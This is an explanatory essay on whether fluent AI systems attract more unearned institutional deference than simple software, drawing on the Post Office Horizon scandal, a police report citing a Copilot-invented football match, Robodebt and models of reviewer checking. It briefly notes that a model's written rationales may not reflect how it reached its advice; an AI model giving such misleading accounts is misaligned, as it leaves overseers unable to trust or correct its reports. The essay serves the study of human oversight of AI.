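# Whether fluent AI systems will receive more unearned institutional deference than simple software

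## The question and its terms

Courts, police forces and welfare agencies act every day on the output of computer programs, mostly without checking it. This usually does no harm because most of the output is right, but when it has been wrong, people have lost money, work and liberty over figures that nobody examined. Until recently, nearly all these programs were *simple software*, which follows fixed rules or arithmetic and produces figures, flags or records. Public bodies now also use large language models, AI systems that write fluent prose and can give reasons for what they write. The question is whether officials and judges will trust these systems beyond what their reliability justifies, and do so to a greater degree than they did with simple software. Almost no studies have compared the two directly, so any answer has to rely on several kinds of partial evidence.

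Between 2000 and 2013, the British Post Office used data from Horizon, its accounting system, to prosecute people who worked in its branches. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that the Post Office presented this data as proof of losses that only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain. But Horizon could show losses that did not exist, and courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people.

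In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave a local safety panel a written report on the supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club. It mentioned a match against West Ham United that nobody ever played. One interviewee told the police inspectorate that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, according to Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. The chief constable had denied that the force used AI; he later admitted it in a letter to MPs, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported. (The panel had advised barring the away fans eight days earlier, before it received the report.)

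In these two cases, the plain accounting program got far more deference than the fluent assistant, but the cases differ in too many other ways to support a general conclusion. Horizon gave no reasons for its figures, and the Post Office defended them for well over a decade, while the false match was discredited within three months. One difference is the *verification effort*, meaning the time and skill it takes to find out whether an output is correct. Anyone with a search engine can check a football fixture in a minute, but checking Horizon's figures was much harder for a postmaster with an unexplained shortfall.

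### Deference, earned and unearned

*Deference* means acting on a system's output without forming an independent judgement of it. A benefits clerk defers to a program if they send a repayment demand because it shows an overpayment, without opening the file.

That isn't a mistake in itself. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the clerk in 80. If she always follows the system she gets 95 right. If she follows her own view whenever the two disagree she gets 80, and if she splits the disagreements at random she lands somewhere in between. Philosophers call this the track-record argument. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets it out as the best case for letting a reliable system's output replace the user's own reasons altogether, and then argues against going that far. On his view the output should join the user's reasons as one more consideration. He names four situations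 in which the user should withhold deference or think again:

- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
- the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account

Otherwise the user defers. So in practice the difference between the two views comes down to whether anybody looks for the exceptions.

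*Unearned deference* is deference beyond what a system's reliability on that kind of task warrants, as when an office relies on a chatbot for legal citations because the chatbot drafts good letters. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying mistake a fallacy of composition, in which people see a system do one narrow thing well and credit it with general competence. *Perceived competence*, how able users believe a system to be, can then rise while the system's measured accuracy on the task stays the same.

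*Reliability* is the share of a system's outputs that are correct on the task people use it for. A payroll program that gets 998 of every 1,000 payslips right is 99.8% reliable on payslips, but that figure doesn't measure its reliability on any other task.

*Overreliance* is accepting an output that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code that contains a security hole, in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They stress that the word describes conduct. Trust is a state of mind, and a tired official may follow a program he distrusts because checking would take all afternoon. Overreliance also differs from unearned deference because it includes only cases where the output is wrong. Suppose a caseworker accepts everything from a system that is right 70% of the time, on a task that requires much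 higher accuracy. Her deference is unearned in all of 100 cases, but she overrelies only in the 30 where the system is wrong, which are the cases experiments usually measure.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated output and to discount, or fail to look for, information that contradicts it. An officer shows it when he goes to the address on the screen even though a neighbour has told him that the family moved out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that researchers had documented this bias in aviation and task monitoring with automation that contained no AI. Any effect of language models would therefore add to an existing tendency.

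### What a language model adds

*Fluency* is the ease and polish of a system's language, which can be the same whether the content is right or wrong. A chatbot can cite a real court judgment and an invented one in the same format and the same confident tone. Ibrahim and colleagues describe citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing as a kind of expert mimicry, and argue that users mistake polish for a sign of accuracy. That inference has some basis with a human writer, because a person who can write a tidy legal memorandum has usually had to learn some law.

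*Hallucination* is plausible generated content that is false or has no source. The West Ham match is one example. Bengio and colleagues list another, a reduced fare for bereaved passengers under a policy that did not exist. Simple software also produces false output, such as Horizon's phantom losses. But a hallucination usually comes with specific details (a date, a competition, an opponent), which people ordinarily look for when they judge whether a statement is true.

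Language models also produce *narrative explanations*, written rationales for their recommendations. A model that advises refusing a claim can add three paragraphs explaining why, but those paragraphs may not describe how it arrived at the advice. Lack and colleagues review work showing that even a model's displayed chain of reasoning may not reflect the process behind its final answer.

### One official's trust and an institution's rules

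*Institutional deference* differs from one person's deference because an organisation builds it into its rules, routines or burdens of proof, and it operates whatever individual employees believe. According to The Postal Museum's *Post Office Horizon Scandal*, postmasters' contracts required them to repay any shortfall, and it was almost impossible for them to prove that Horizon had caused it. A postmaster would still owe the money under the contract even if an auditor privately thought the figure was absurd.

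In the West Midlands case, by contrast, the rules required a check and people bypassed it. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating material, but Cooke found that some of what went into the report had never passed through it. Training might help with that, but it would not fix a contract that puts the burden of proof on the person least able to meet it.

Formal safeguards can hide institutional deference too. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems can in practice make the decisions even where humans formally have the final say, because the systems shape the choices those humans see. An official who signs 200 recommendations a day exercises judgement on very few of them, despite having authority over all. Laboratory experiments seldom capture this, since they measure how often individuals follow advice. A high rate in the laboratory may matter little in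 an agency with a strong appeals process, and a low rate may matter little where the rules treat the system's output as proof.

### Why the question arises in the debate on AI risk

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns very capable systems with bad aims. A reassuring reply is roughly that early systems are weak and can do only limited harm, so their failures will be survivable and people can learn from them before anything stronger arrives.

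The weak point is the second step. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contains a more careful version, in which AI systems that do not seek power may still cause a lot of harm, but the power they already have makes that harm easier to limit. The limit there is the power a system holds, which differs from its capability. The Post Office's Horizon software kept branch accounts imperfectly, had no goals and could not persuade anyone. By mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for redress, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, because the Post Office had used its contracts and powers of prosecution to enforce Horizon's figures. If harm depends on the authority people give a system, low capability does not limit that harm.

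The Post Office also learned poorly from the failure, because those in charge have to accept that a system has failed before they can learn from it. Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as Horizon reached the branches, but the Post Office kept denying that the system produced false data.

Horizon did nothing to keep itself in use, and the Post Office could have stopped relying on it at any time. In that respect, the case is less worrying than the scenarios people fear most. But Bengio and colleagues also define a *passive* loss of control, in which wide adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions and other important functions. This can happen without any system resisting control, simply because people stop checking its output.

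The question is whether, as systems improve, their authority grows faster than their reliability, which here means the share of their outputs that are correct. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. They found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, but they define reliability differently. Their overall score combines consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, and predictability, which is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that fails a task every time gets full marks on their consistency measure. The share of correct outputs did rise. The qualities that lagged are closer to the clues a user would need to know when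 to defer, and a system that is right more often but no easier to judge invites people to defer without checking whether they should. Newer models have come out since, and the gap may have changed.

Authority is much harder to count. Bengio and colleagues report that 46% of workers in the United States used general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% in December 2024, but a worker who has a chatbot tidy an email has given it no authority over anyone. A better measure would be the number of decisions about other people that are based on output nobody reviewed.

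### Three questions that can have different answers

"Will fluent AI get more unearned deference?" runs together at least three questions.

1. When a fluent system is wrong, do people accept the error more often than they accepted errors from simple software?
2. Are there more *uncaught errors* in total, that is, more wrong outputs that people act on because nobody stopped them?
3. Is it harder for an affected person to contest an error?

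Staff can accept a larger share of a system's wrong outputs even as the total number of errors they let through falls, as some invented figures show. An old program handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Staff catch half of those, so 50 errors get through. Its replacement gets only 40 wrong, but staff check it less carefully and catch 10, so 30 get through. Staff now accept 75% of wrong outputs instead of 50%, yet fewer errors get through. If the agency then sends 3,000 cases through the new system, 90 errors get through at the same rates.

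Real data are similarly ambiguous. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 1,339 AI incidents reported from 2015 to 2025 and identified those in which people had relied on a system without adequate checking. The yearly number of these cases rose as AI spread, but their share of all incidents stayed roughly level. This is consistent with people missing more errors in total without becoming more likely to miss each one. The evidence is weak because the database includes only reported incidents, language models labelled them (with a check by one author), and the count covers every kind of AI.

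Contesting an error is a separate matter because it concerns the people errors still affect, however few they are. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a practical test, which is whether the person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. Fluency could make an error easier or harder to contest. An invented football match is a specific claim that anyone can look up and disprove, whereas a bare shortfall gives a postmaster nothing to refute. But a well-written rationale may satisfy a reviewer who ought to have looked further. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that such explanations may prove only that an agency can tell a good story about its system's outputs. It would have courts defer to an agency's audits instead, so a challenger would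 have to engage with the agency's documentation rather than simply assert that the system is untrustworthy. That is reasonable enough for a large company, but a benefits claimant without an expert may find it close to the position the postmasters were in.

### Four positions

People who expect fluency to attract trust answer yes to the first question. Lack and colleagues argue that people trust calculators and clocks as instruments, according to how well they have worked, while displayed reasoning makes a chatbot look like a thinker entitled to deference. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. The Horizon case fits their argument poorly, because there an institution treated an instrument's readings as beyond dispute.

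Others expect suspicion, because many people have heard that chatbots make things up. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study by the AI company Anthropic, covering more than 80,000 people, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But people who say they worry about unreliability may not check what an AI system tells them.

A third group thinks the language matters little compared with institutional incentives. Organisations want decisions that are quick, cheap and defensible, and on this view the Post Office would have defended a chatbot as stubbornly as it defended Horizon.

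Finally, better systems may earn the trust they get. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points to research suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions, and that AI systems can make better diagnoses than many doctors. Where that holds, refusing to defer also harms people. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that a more capable system's errors are harder to detect because its outputs are more convincing. Both claims can be true, since a system could deserve more trust on average than anything before it, and a person it misjudges could still find it harder to be believed.

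## Why simple software was believed

When a Post Office branch balanced its accounts, Horizon compared the cash and stock the postmaster had declared with what it calculated the branch should hold. If the declared amount was lower, Horizon showed the difference as a shortfall, and courts accepted that figure. Any claim that fluent AI will receive more deference has to start from how much a program like this received, and why.

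### From proof to presumption

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who wanted to rely on a computer printout had to show that the computer was working. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a public call for evidence, sets out the old rule and its replacement. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not admit a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless the party relying on it showed two things:

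- there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate
- the computer had been operating properly at all material times, or any fault had not affected the document or its accuracy

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. It believed that most computer errors were either easy to spot or came from bad data entry, and that certifying every part of a modern system was becoming impractical. Parliament repealed the section in a 1999 Act. From 2000 the courts applied a common-law presumption that a computer was operating correctly at the relevant time.

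A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the program may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. This threshold is modest on paper, but it rests on the assumption that errors are easy to spot, and a false shortfall in Horizon looked exactly like a real one.

Section 69 was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, so the scandal can't be blamed entirely on its repeal. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working, so the witness did not need to be a computing expert. While section 69 was still in force, the Post Office also prosecuted people on figures from Capture, an older program that branches used in the 1990s. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for these postmasters, told peers in March 2026 that the program was wrong and that there were fewer than 30 such cases,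 according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a website's copy of the official record. The first case was then on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. If those convictions prove unsafe, courts believed a faulty program too readily even when the law required proof that the computer was working properly.

### What a defendant needed

Once the prosecution had put Horizon's figure before a court, it could rely largely on the presumption that the computer was working properly to prove that money was missing, and the person in charge of the branch was the obvious suspect. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, argued in February 2026 that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases.

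To escape that position, a postmaster first needed a reason to suspect the software, which the shortfall itself did not give her. She then needed the transaction data and the records of known faults, but Fujitsu, which supplied and ran Horizon, held the fault records. Finally, she needed someone who understood both software and accounts, and the money to pay them before the trial. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* says more generally that the evidence needed to rebut the presumption is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system.

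Many postmasters never tested the presumption because they pleaded guilty, often to false accounting, after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. In some cases, it agreed on condition that they did not blame Horizon.

A defendant with a computing expert could still lose if the expert could not get access to the system. Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, had such an expert when she contested a charge of theft at her trial in 2010. Her lawyers asked the court to halt the case because the Post Office had not disclosed enough of the data. The court refused, and the jury convicted her. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2021.

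Horizon was not thoroughly examined in court until 555 claimants brought a civil action. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them from proving that the system was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. No defendant facing a criminal trial alone could have paid for a case on that scale. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so.

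### An unfinished reform

The presumption remained in place after that judgment. In November 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists gave the Ministry of Justice the proposals it had requested for better ways of proving computer evidence (IALS, *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, 2020). The ministry opened its call for evidence more than four years later, in January 2025. In the ministry's announcement, Sarah Sackman, the minister responsible, criticised "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence.

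Much of the difficulty is in deciding which evidence a new rule should cover. The ministry warned that if Parliament simply brought back section 69, it could now apply to everything from a bank's accounting software to a text message. The ministry therefore proposed to separate evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely captures. The new rule would cover Horizon's accounts, automated fraud detection and AI output, but not photographs, emails or breathalyser readings. Leaving out breathalysers is odd, since the device calculates its reading and a driver can lose a licence over it. But the ministry also worried about disrupting high-volume prosecutions, and it gave driving offences as an example.

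The government raised the same worry about volume in 2024, when it said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a change could impede prosecutors. Baroness Kidron, another supporter of reform, quoted that statement and answered, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, that evidence so pervasive could hardly be allowed to remain above the law. Other countries' experience gives her some support. In the March debate Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, described a letter from the justice minister Baroness Levitt that compared rules abroad. In France, parties must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. Germany requires a system to meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on its output, and India requires authentication through a strict statutory process. He observed that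 criminal justice in these countries had not ground to a halt. However, he was summarising the letter in support of his own side, and a rule that is strict on paper may be easy to satisfy in practice, as section 69 was.

Reformers tried twice to use the Victims and Courts Bill to change the law. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69, then withdrew the amendment. In March she proposed a narrower version, which Parallel Parliament reproduces. It would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have let most routine evidence through, which would have met much of the objection about volume, but it would have done less for a postmaster who pleaded guilty because she did not know there was anything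 to challenge.

She withdrew that amendment too. After meeting Baroness Levitt, Lord Arbuthnot had the impression that she meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. Baroness Chakrabarti said that much would depend on the detail of those rules and of guidance for prosecutors. The Bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). On 9 September, almost 17 months after the call for evidence closed, the ministry was still promising on its page to summarise the responses "in due course". By then, the government that issued the call had left office.

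The delay in changing the legal presumption that computers work correctly is evidence about institutional deference. A juror who learned in 2019 that Horizon produced false shortfalls could change her mind that afternoon, but the presumption was still in place more than six years later, even though ministers had publicly acknowledged the problem.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

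Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied on simple division. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported. Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits. Averaging would give him an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which he had truthfully reported nothing. The agency asked people to explain such discrepancies, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and could raise a debt if they did not. This reversed the burden of proof, because the agency would normally have had to prove the debt. The government had also counted the expected savings in its budget, which gave it a reason not to examine the method closely. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was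 neither fair nor legal. Understanding its central flaw, unlike those in Horizon, required no access to code.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims to examine. The model was less simple than Horizon because it learned from past cases, but its output was only a score, which foreign nationality could raise. Officials examined high-scoring claims without seeing why they had scored highly. A high score should mean only that someone ought to check the claim, but officials often treated suspicion as a finding, stopped payments and pursued parents as fraudsters. Until 2019 the highest administrative court upheld a strict reading of the law under which parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small unpaid contribution. The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The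 software started many of these investigations, but the severity came from the law and from officials' readiness to presume fraud.

### Four sources of authority

These programs had authority because legal rules supported them, figures look objective, the institution had an interest in the result, and the result was hard to challenge.

The legal rules are the easiest to document. English courts presumed that Horizon worked, and the Australian agency put the burden of proof on the claimant. A judge with serious doubts about computers in general would still have had to apply the presumption.

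The effect of software's apparent objectivity is harder to isolate, because judges and jurors met it and the presumption at the same time, and no trial record can separate the two. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, the computer scientist Thimbleby describes the intuition that machines as impressive as computers must also be very reliable. Software can seem competent in this way without producing any fluent language. A shortfall stated to the penny also looks like a measurement, although a figure's precision has no bearing on whether it is right.

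Figures can also mislead when people trust software at one task because it is accurate at another. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software gets 99.9% of the 120,000 yearly balances right. The other 120 balances show false shortfalls. If thefts cause another 60 shortfalls in the same year, two out of every three shortfalls are false. These numbers are invented, but they show how a program could be excellent at bookkeeping while the shortfalls it reports are very poor evidence of theft.

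The Post Office had an obvious interest in Horizon being right. It was the supposed victim of the thefts, investigated them, and brought many of the prosecutions. If Horizon was wrong, past convictions were in doubt and the Post Office owed postmasters money. Courts also have their own software to protect. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations that the courts service in England and Wales had covered up a bug that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or hidden from view.

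The expense and difficulty of contesting errors discouraged individuals and also made the program look more reliable than it was. When a postmaster quietly repaid a false shortfall, or a claimant paid a debt because he could not find an old payslip, the institution's books recorded a loss recovered. An official looking at those books would see a system whose findings people mostly accepted, and the next person to complain had to argue against that record.

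A bare number, with no fluent prose around it, was enough to send people to prison when it was backed by a rule and an institution with something to lose, so fluent systems are being compared against a high baseline. In a court that already presumes a computer's output to be correct, more persuasive output can add little deference. If fluency makes a difference, it should be easier to see where rules and institutional interests are weak, as when an official consults a chatbot on his own initiative and no rule requires him to believe it. An institution could also attach the same presumptions and targets to a language model, and then it would be very hard to tell how much of the resulting deference was due to fluency.

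### Why the cases give no rate

People know about Horizon, Robodebt and the Dutch affair because they went badly wrong. These cases show that institutions can defer to simple software to an extreme degree, but not how often this happens. To calculate a rate of overreliance, a researcher would need to know how many wrong outputs a system produced and how many of them people accepted as correct. The inquiries began with the people who had been harmed, so errors that staff caught early had little chance of entering the record.

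Older systems have also had more time for their errors to be exposed. Horizon reached branches around 2000, Computer Weekly published the first accounts from postmasters in 2009, and the High Court ruled in 2019. Public bodies have used fluent language models for only a few years. Counting the known scandals on each side would therefore make the newer technology look better than it should, because an error as hard to prove as a false Horizon shortfall might not have been exposed yet.

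## When a better system leaves more errors uncaught

The scandals cannot supply a rate of uncaught errors, but some simple arithmetic shows what the rate depends on, and why it can rise when a system improves. Let N be the number of decisions in which an office uses a system, e the system's error rate, v the share of outputs that staff check, and d the chance that a check finds an error when there is one. Then:

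Uncaught errors = N × e × (1 − v × d)

A wrong output gets through if nobody checks it or if the checker misses the error. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same structure to model people who are paid to review AI output. The formula is not specific to language models. With Horizon, d was low for almost everyone.

A better system has a lower error rate, e, so fewer errors get through if nothing else changes. But people decide how much to check based partly on how often they expect to find an error.

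### When a check is worth doing

Suppose a reviewer bears a loss L whenever a wrong output gets past her, and each check takes time and effort c, measured in the same units as L. A check saves her the loss only if the output is wrong and she notices, so it is worth e × d × L on average, where e is the error rate and d is the chance that she notices an error when she checks. If she considers only her own loss and effort, she will check when e × d × L exceeds c, or equivalently when e is above c ÷ (d × L).

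In an invented example, L is 200, c is 5 and d is 0.8, so checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 5 ÷ 160, or 3.125%. The office makes 10,000 decisions a year with a system that is wrong 5% of the time. The expected benefit of a check is 8, which is more than c, so she checks everything, catches 400 of the 500 errors and misses 100. Then the office buys a better system that is wrong only 2% of the time. The expected benefit of a check falls to 3.20, which is less than c, so she stops checking and misses all 200 errors.

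The table shows the same invented office at several error rates. Total cost is the cost of the checks plus the losses from uncaught errors.

| Error rate | Does she check? | Wrong outputs | Uncaught errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 500 | 100 | 70,000 |
| 3.2% | Yes | 320 | 64 | 62,800 |
| 3% | No | 300 | 300 | 60,000 |
| 2% | No | 200 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 1% | No | 100 | 100 | 20,000 |

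Total cost keeps falling as the error rate falls, so the reviewer isn't irrational to stop checking. If she had kept checking everything at a 2% error rate, only 40 errors would have got through, but the total cost would have been 58,000 instead of 40,000. Even so, without her checks, the new system would let through fewer errors than the old one only if it were wrong less than 1% of the time.

The jump between 3.2% and 3% happens because this reviewer either does a full check or none. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, lets the reviewer choose how long to look instead, with each extra minute finding less than the one before. A reviewer who knows the true error rate then trims her checks as the system improves, and the trimming exactly cancels the improvement. The share of outputs with an uncaught error stays flat until the system is good enough to leave alone, and only then falls.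 A better system makes her work "faster, not cleaner", but it never lets more errors through. (If she stops looking once she has found one error, slightly more do get through as the system improves: 0.84% of outputs when the system is wrong 2% of the time, against 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time.)

So the size of the problem depends on whether people check less or stop checking altogether. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) argues that we should expect sudden changes in behaviour wherever checking is costly, whatever the shape of the costs. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which one AI model checked figures in AI-written briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewing model checked either everything or nothing, and switched near the point where checking and not checking cost the same. This result fits the table better than the smooth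 version does, but the reviewer was an AI model with its costs stated in the prompt, and people may behave differently.

### When not checking is a mistake

At 2%, the reviewer in the table has good grounds for deferring because she knows the error rate, she bears the whole loss, and her checks work as well as she thinks they do. In offices, at least one of these conditions often doesn't hold.

Suppose the system is wrong 5% of the time but she believes the figure is 2%. She stops checking, 500 errors get through instead of 100, and the total cost is 100,000 instead of 70,000. Her timesheet shows the time she saved but not the cost of the errors. In one of Lijo's examples, a worker who thinks a system makes a tenth as many errors as it does appears to save 12 minutes a task, but loses more than 33 once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor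 loses about a fifth as much time. The AI reviewer in the experiment also checked too little when its prompt understated the error rate tenfold. It checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

A better AI can also produce worse results when people overrate it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with fixed hours who can review each project carefully or finish more projects. She knows from the AI's version or price how advanced it is, but not how well that carries over to her own task. If she judges the AI correctly, a more capable AI always raises the number of successful projects. If she overrates it, a more capable AI can lower that number over some range of capability, because she cuts back on review faster than the AI improves.

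This assumption fits language models better than it fits simple software. An accounting program does one job, and staff who use it for years may learn where it fails. A language model may draft letters, translate and summarise evidence in the same office, with a different error rate for each task, and the supplier may replace it within months. Qi and Wang give both as reasons why experience may not correct people's misjudgements. Reviewers also can't learn how often the system is wrong once they stop checking its output.

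The calculation changes again when someone else bears most of the loss. Suppose a wrong refusal still costs 200, but 180 of that falls on the claimant and only 20 on the reviewer. Checking is then worthwhile for the reviewer only if the error rate is above 31.25%. At 5%, a check is worth 0.80 to her and costs 5, so she checks nothing and 500 errors get through. The total cost is again 100,000, whereas checking everything would have reduced it to 70,000. This can happen even when she knows the error rate and doesn't trust the system. The same incentive is enough to explain Robodebt, where the claimant bore most of the cost of a false debt.

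An obvious remedy is to hold the user liable for any harm. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, model a decision made with an algorithm's advice that can harm a third party. Full liability for the user works best if she judges the algorithm's accuracy correctly. If she overrates it, shifting part of the liability to the manufacturer can work better, because the manufacturer could otherwise profit from her mistake by choosing the wrong level of accuracy.

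If polish makes errors harder to spot, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, fluency matters mainly because it lowers d, the chance that a check catches an error. Suppose it halves d from 0.8 to 0.4. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 6.25%, so at 5% the reviewer stops checking and all 500 errors get through. If she hasn't noticed that her checks have become less effective, she keeps checking and signs off on 300 wrong outputs.

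But fluent output can also be easier to check, because it often contains names, dates and sources that a reviewer can look up. If working links to the sources cut the cost of a check, c, from 5 to 2, checking becomes worthwhile at error rates above 1.25%. The reviewer with the 2% system starts checking again, only 40 errors get through, and the total cost falls from 40,000 to 28,000. In Lijo's model too, while a system still needs checking, lowering c reduces uncaught errors but making the system more accurate does not. A fluent system is therefore worse than a bare figure from Horizon if its polish leads reviewers to miss more errors than its details help them catch, which probably differs from task to task.

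Another problem with d is unrelated to prose. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are very costly, points out that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. If so, d falls as e falls, and an office that orders its staff to check everything will benefit less from those checks as the system improves.

### More decisions

A more accurate system can also do more harm simply because people use it more. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency, while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals therefore rise by half, even though nobody has misjudged anything.

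The increase in uncaught errors is larger if the number of reviewers stays the same. Suppose the office in the table goes from 10,000 decisions with a 5% error rate to 30,000 with a 2.5% error rate, and a rule requires staff to do the same number of checks as before. They can now check only a third of the outputs, so 550 errors get through, up from 100.

The number of uncaught errors can rise without increasing the risk to each person. In the review-agency example, an application is half as likely as before to be wrongly approved. Whether the change is harmful overall depends on what the extra applications are worth and whether the agency can correct three wrong approvals instead of two.

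### The accuracy paradox and the reply to it

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call a broader version of this problem the *accuracy paradox*. They argue that as a system's measured accuracy rises, users move from "it is usually right" to "this answer is right", accept its answers and check them less, so the remaining errors do more damage. They think that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% can cause serious trouble in law or medicine, because users can't tell which answers are wrong. They criticize regulators, including the UK's data protection authority, for treating accuracy as the main remedy for hallucination, and want them to ask for other things in addition to accuracy, such as a clear expression of uncertainty. The argument is mostly conceptual, and the paper does not measure how much less people check.

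Economists have reached a similar conclusion from the employer's side. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. An employer may then rationally give up on review, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps reviewers attentive. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the amount needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer.

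Their solution is for the office to plant wrong outputs in a small share of files and pay a bonus to reviewers who find them, so that checking is worthwhile however rarely the system itself fails. Take the reviewer who bears only 20 of the loss and works with the 5% system. If the office plants errors in 5% of her files and pays 110 for each one she finds, a check is worth slightly more than 5 to her, so she checks. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and a public office would have to be certain of removing them all before they reached a claimant.

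The paradox has an answer in the table, where the total cost falls from 70,000 to 40,000 when the reviewer stops checking at 2%. A reviewer who keeps checking a very good system wastes time. She may also introduce errors by "correcting" outputs that were right, which the formula assumes never happens. Collins (2024) makes this point in *Human-AI collaboration* about an experiment in which the better AI was right in 85% of cases by itself, but recruiters using it were right in only about 74%.

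The reply is right about total cost, but it does not follow that everyone is better off. Suppose the office minimises total cost, so its staff check everything at 5% and nothing at 2%, and claimants again bear 180 of each loss of 200. Moving to the better system cuts the office's own costs from 52,000 to 4,000 but doubles the claimants' losses from 18,000 to 36,000. The office saves enough to compensate every claimant who loses money and still come out ahead, but it would have to identify them, and it no longer checks for errors.

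### How reliable current models are

How much checking makes sense depends on how far error rates have really fallen. They have fallen in most recent measurements, but some of the improvement comes from models declining to answer.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on a benchmark of knowledge and hallucination. Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are not the share of all answers that are wrong. Accuracy rose by only 4 points, so most of the change must have come from Astra declining to answer questions on which Sol would have guessed. This is a real gain for an office because staff can tell from a refusal, but not from a confident guess, that they have to find the answer themselves.

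OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that, in the company's own tests, Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol on conversations that users had flagged for such errors. OpenAI warns that these cases are unusually hard and that the rates do not describe everyday use. The Next Web (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%.

Newer versions have not always made fewer errors. According to Aigazine's account of an earlier OpenAI system card, 7.3% of GPT-5's responses contained a major error, compared with 8.8% of GPT-5.1's and 5.8% of GPT-5.2's. The same article reports that only 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were incorrect. A reviewer who approves whole responses needs the 5.8% figure, and would check far too little if she relied on the 0.8% figure.

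In one narrow task, the lowest measured error rate has hardly changed. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counts how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. The five models it tested, none of them among today's strongest, invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned. The best model in a 2024 study invented 3.59%. Refusals complicate the ranking here too. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned but the lowest per response, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts.

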